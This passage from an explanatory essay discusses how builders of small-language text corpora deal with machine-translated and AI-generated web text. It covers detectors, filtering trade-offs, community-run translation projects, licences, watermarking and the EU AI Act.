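A cut-off date is simpler. Pages that Common Crawl collected before late 2022 can't contain text from ChatGPT, so a corpus builder can use only those. But this wouldn't remove machine translation, since Thompson and colleagues found so much apparent machine translation in crawls from 2020 or earlier. To exclude free online translation as well, the cut-off would have to be in 1997, when few small languages had many web pages. A cut-off also discards everything people have written since.

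Penedo and colleagues also filter small-language corpora for text in the wrong language. For each language, they listed words that are common in it and uncommon in others, then measured the share of documents containing none of these words. The share was above 10% in about a third of some 1,900 languages, and for those languages they used the lists to remove documents. In a manual check of three languages, precision, the share of text in the right language, improved by almost 30% for some. This filter can matter more than removing machine text, because sometimes over 90% of a small corpus is in a larger related language. But machine translations into the right language usually pass the filter because they contain the listed words.

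### A worked example with a detector

Builders need a detector to catch the machine text that these rules miss. In tests by Yemanberhan and colleagues on conversational Swahili, GPT-5 correctly labelled 80% of human translations and 38% of machine translations without being given any examples. These results serve here as an illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus.

Suppose a corpus has 10 million words, 60% of them synthetic, and the builder deletes every sentence that GPT-5 labels as machine-made. After filtering, 62% of the 6 million synthetic words and 80% of the 4 million human words remain.

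| Corpus | Human words | Synthetic words | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 4.00 million | 6.00 million | 60% |
| After filtering with GPT-5 | 3.20 million | 3.72 million | 54% |
| After filtering with a detector that is right 84% of the time | 3.36 million | 0.96 million | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with new human text added | 5.16 million | 6.00 million | 54% |

Filtering with GPT-5 lowers the synthetic share by only six percentage points and deletes a fifth of the human text. About a quarter of the words it deletes were written by humans. In the toy model, the excess error falls by 22%, but the model also has less human text to learn from, which could raise its error.

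The third row is more encouraging, but it uses XLM-R's average score on longer passages of conversational Swahili, which is probably too high for real web pages. It also depends on the assumption that the classifier is equally accurate on human and machine text.

In the last row, the builder adds 1.16 million human words without deleting anything, which lowers the synthetic share as much as filtering with GPT-5. At 500 words an hour, writing them would take one person about 2,300 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

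### Who loses text to a filter

An English corpus could lose a fifth of its human text at random and still contain trillions of words. In a small corpus, many words occur only once, and at that rate each has a 20% chance of disappearing with its sentence. A word that occurs in five separate sentences has only a 0.03% chance of disappearing, provided the detector's mistakes are random.

A detector's errors may be more common in some dialects than in others. If it wrongly flagged 60% of the sentences in one dialect, a word that occurred only five times, all in that dialect, would have an 8% chance of disappearing from the corpus. Jarvis and colleagues worry that automatic filters will remove rare but authentic usage and leave machine text in place. They cite C4, whose builders discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". That rule also removed pages in which minority groups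 had reclaimed a slur.

They did not test a detector on a small language. The human text that a detector wrongly removes would depend on how it works. One that flags predictable text should delete weather reports and official notices more often than unusual dialect, while a quality filter that discards unpredictable text would delete the dialect more often. Using both could remove human writing of both kinds.

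*ReMova* (2026), a study of English–Belarusian translation, offers slight evidence that filtering may narrow vocabulary. It trained the same models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same data. Cleaning raised BLEU scores for every model in every subject area, with one tiny exception. On chrF++, which also gives credit for matching sequences of letters, models trained on the uncleaned data scored higher in three cases, which would fit that data's slightly wider vocabulary. This evidence is indirect because the cleaning removed noise in general, not machine text in particular.

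Builders can filter text much more strictly when they already know it is synthetic, because they don't risk discarding human writing. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports discarding about half of a set of machine-translated Hindi training examples without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Professional translation for 115 languages

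Human text is expensive, so the choice of what to write or translate matters. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google dataset of professional translations into 115 languages with little data. It has 6.1 million translated words, an average of just over 50,000 per language, or roughly 1% of a five-million-word corpus.

One part consists of 863 English sentences, translated into 81 languages, that together cover about 5,500 common words. To choose them, a program repeatedly picked the sentence with the highest share of words still on its list, then removed those words from the list. In a trial on nine languages, models trained on sentences chosen this way scored 31.7 on chrF, a version of chrF++ that counts only letters, while models trained on randomly chosen sentences scored 30.5. Applied to the entire English web, however, the method tended to select nonsense that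 contained many useful words, so a researcher reviewed and edited the candidates by hand.

The other part has 584 English documents on a wide range of subjects, translated into 100 languages, though as few as 66 were translated for languages with fewer speakers. A language model wrote the English originals, so the translations have human wording but machine-made content, the reverse of an ordinary machine-translated page. Three people checked each document for factual errors, and the dataset marks any document in which at least one of them found an error.

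Google told the translators not to use Google Translate and compared their work with Google Translate's output. The comparison raised suspicions in very few languages. Caswell and colleagues could not check fluency, because for some languages they had no trusted native speakers outside the translation agency.

They then trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on the translations together with an earlier Google word list.

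| Languages | chrF before | chrF after |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the sentence translations | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| Those with the document translations | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| 38 with both, already supported by translation systems | 40.2 | 42.1 |

Languages that already had translation software gained about half as much as the others. Showing the original model ten well-chosen examples with each sentence achieved more than half of the gain in the first two rows, without any training. A newer model might gain less from such examples. All the source text was originally in English, so the translations can contain translationese and little about local life. Caswell and colleagues want future datasets to start from text first written in the languages themselves.

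### Recordings, books and archives

Some human text already exists offline, and Pava and colleagues suggest using text-recognition software on scanned pages and speech recognition on recordings. At 130 words a minute, about 640 hours of speech contain five million words, though someone still has to check the transcripts. A speech recogniser trained on little data may replace a rare word with a common one that sounds similar, which would remove some of the rare words the recordings were meant to preserve.

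Another advantage of old material, such as a book printed in 1960, is that it can't contain machine translation from the web. Jarvis and colleagues want governments, policymakers and universities to build collections that are guaranteed to be human-written. They consider the existing curated datasets for small languages too limited to preserve those languages' cultures. Such collections could also provide the clean human examples that detectors need.

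### Corpora that speakers build and govern

Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation platform that the Hula community started and controls. It grew out of a WhatsApp group discussion about whether AI could speed up Bible translation. So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 Hula translations of English sentences, typically eight words long. They finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a later batch of 1,500 in three days.

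Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, check the translations for clarity, consistency and cultural fit before an administrator exports them. They approved 91% of the translations at the first attempt and returned the rest with comments. They noticed many loanwords from Tok Pisin, a national language, such as *ketolo* for "kettle". The corpus therefore records how people write Hula now, whereas a web corpus with a cut-off date would exclude recent writing.

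The technology has cost less than $20. Members, most of whom live in cities, contribute the money to pay translators 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate, the whole corpus of about 100,000 words would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars, and five million words would cost about 62,500 kina. But the payment is closer to a prize than a wage, and these estimates exclude the reviewers' time. A project fifty times as large might also run out of volunteers.

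Projects in larger languages can collect text faster. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a one-year project that gathered 30,000 sentences in each of the Kenyan languages Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. If the sentences average ten words, that is about 300,000 words per language. The organisers chose contributors for their command of the language instead of accepting anyone and removing bad sentences later.

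Anyone can use that project's voice recordings for free and without credit, and the paper raises the concern that language communities may not benefit. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different licence and applies it to a set of Xhosa recordings. Researchers and African companies may use the recordings for free, while companies from elsewhere must pay. The licence requires that this income be spent on more data in the same language.

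Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could increase the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. Their stated assumptions don't seem to support this. If monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter, a year's income would be about 16% of that cost, enough for perhaps 1.6 more hours at the same cost per hour. The dataset also adds speech but no new text, because eight speakers read aloud from an existing government magazine. A similar licence could still fund writing if enough companies paid.

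*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) notes that the trust and fair licences needed for shared control take time to establish, which limits how quickly such datasets can grow. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for making dialect resources with language models, still recommends that speakers help review possible harms and decide what to release. It also recommends restricting access when publication could put a community at risk.

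The same kind of review could keep bad machine text off the web, since a speaker would check it before a crawler could collect it. The corrected text would still differ from ordinary human writing. Yemanberhan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that machine translations corrected by people can have more translationese than unaided human translations. A speaker may fix every error and leave the English sentence structure. It would therefore help if corpus builders labeled corrected machine translation separately from human text.

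### Labels and watermarks

If machine text carried a reliable mark, builders could remove that text without guessing. A label in a page's code is easy to read but disappears when someone copies the text. A *watermark* is a pattern in the choice of words. In one common method, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

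Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A human text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, and 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A builder can therefore choose how much human text to lose. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would discard 1% of the human text, compared with 20% in the GPT-5 example.

Translation removes much of this signal because it replaces all the tokens. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) tested two methods designed to survive translation. Both put words with the same meaning, such as "house", *maison* and *casa*, on the same list. The researchers had a model write watermarked English text, translated it with Google Translate, and set the detectors to flag 1% of unmarked text.

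| Language group | Watermarked text caught, X-SIR | Watermarked text caught, X-KGW |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| Medium-resource | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| Low-resource | 10.9% | 22.4% |
| Tamil alone | 4.9% | 17.2% |

The methods depend on words appearing whole in the model's vocabulary, but models split most words of less common languages into pieces. The low-resource group includes Vietnamese, Persian and Ukrainian, which have plenty of web text, so results for Faroese could be worse.

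Mohamed and Gubri recover much of the watermark signal by translating the suspect text back. Their program, STEAM, translates each text into up to 20 of 133 languages and keeps the translation with the strongest watermark. On average, it caught 37 percentage points more watermarked text than earlier methods. Twenty translations per page would take a lot of computation for the English web, but the Faroese part of FineWeb2 has only about 262,000 documents, so checking them all would take around five million translations.

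However, if a person wrote the English article and software translated it, there is no watermark to recover unless the translation software adds one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that watermarking Spanish, French and Russian text strongly enough for easy detection changed its meaning more than it did for English text. Part of the difference may come from the measure of meaning, which is probably more accurate in English. The test did not include any small languages.

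The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as machine-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) include text that mixes human and machine writing but exclude very short outputs such as captions.

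The guidelines also exempt AI-generated translations, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to avoid deceiving readers, since a translation keeps the meaning of its source. But for small languages, it leaves out the kind of synthetic text that probably matters most. Older pages will also remain unmarked, even if companies mark new text.

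### Whether communities should use machine text

Because filters work poorly and marks are incomplete, some people argue that small communities should keep machine text out from the start. A bad page is easier to refuse than to find later, and a language with few online readers may not have anyone to correct it. The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia followed this reasoning in part. Jarvis and colleagues understand why a community might add synthetic text to stay represented, but they call doing so poisoning its data. A community may also not want technology companies' software to determine how its language looks in print. Pava and colleagues describe deep distrust of these companies, rooted in a long history of exploitation.

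The opposing argument is that refusing machine text also harms people. Pava and colleagues point out that people who can't use their language on a phone or computer may miss health bulletins and evacuation orders. Refusal could also prolong the scarcity loop they describe. If the alternative to an imperfect translated page is no page, readers could wait indefinitely for human writers to produce one. Jarvis and colleagues accept much of this argument. They consider human text better but expect communities to need generative models to keep up economically.

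The two sides disagree partly about what people would write without chatbots. If a chatbot draft replaces an article that a speaker would have written, the human share of text falls and the language loses that speaker's wording. If a chatbot helps someone who writes little to publish more of their own sentences, human text could increase. No study seems to have measured which happens more often in a small language, and the answer may differ between a community with a newspaper and one without a standard spelling.

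They also tend to have different uses in mind. The experiments in which synthetic text helped a small language used labelled training files, while the damage on Wikipedia came from unlabelled public pages. A community could give developers the labelled files and publish only text its reviewers had approved. That would protect the web corpus but not help a reader who needs a flood warning before a reviewer can approve it.
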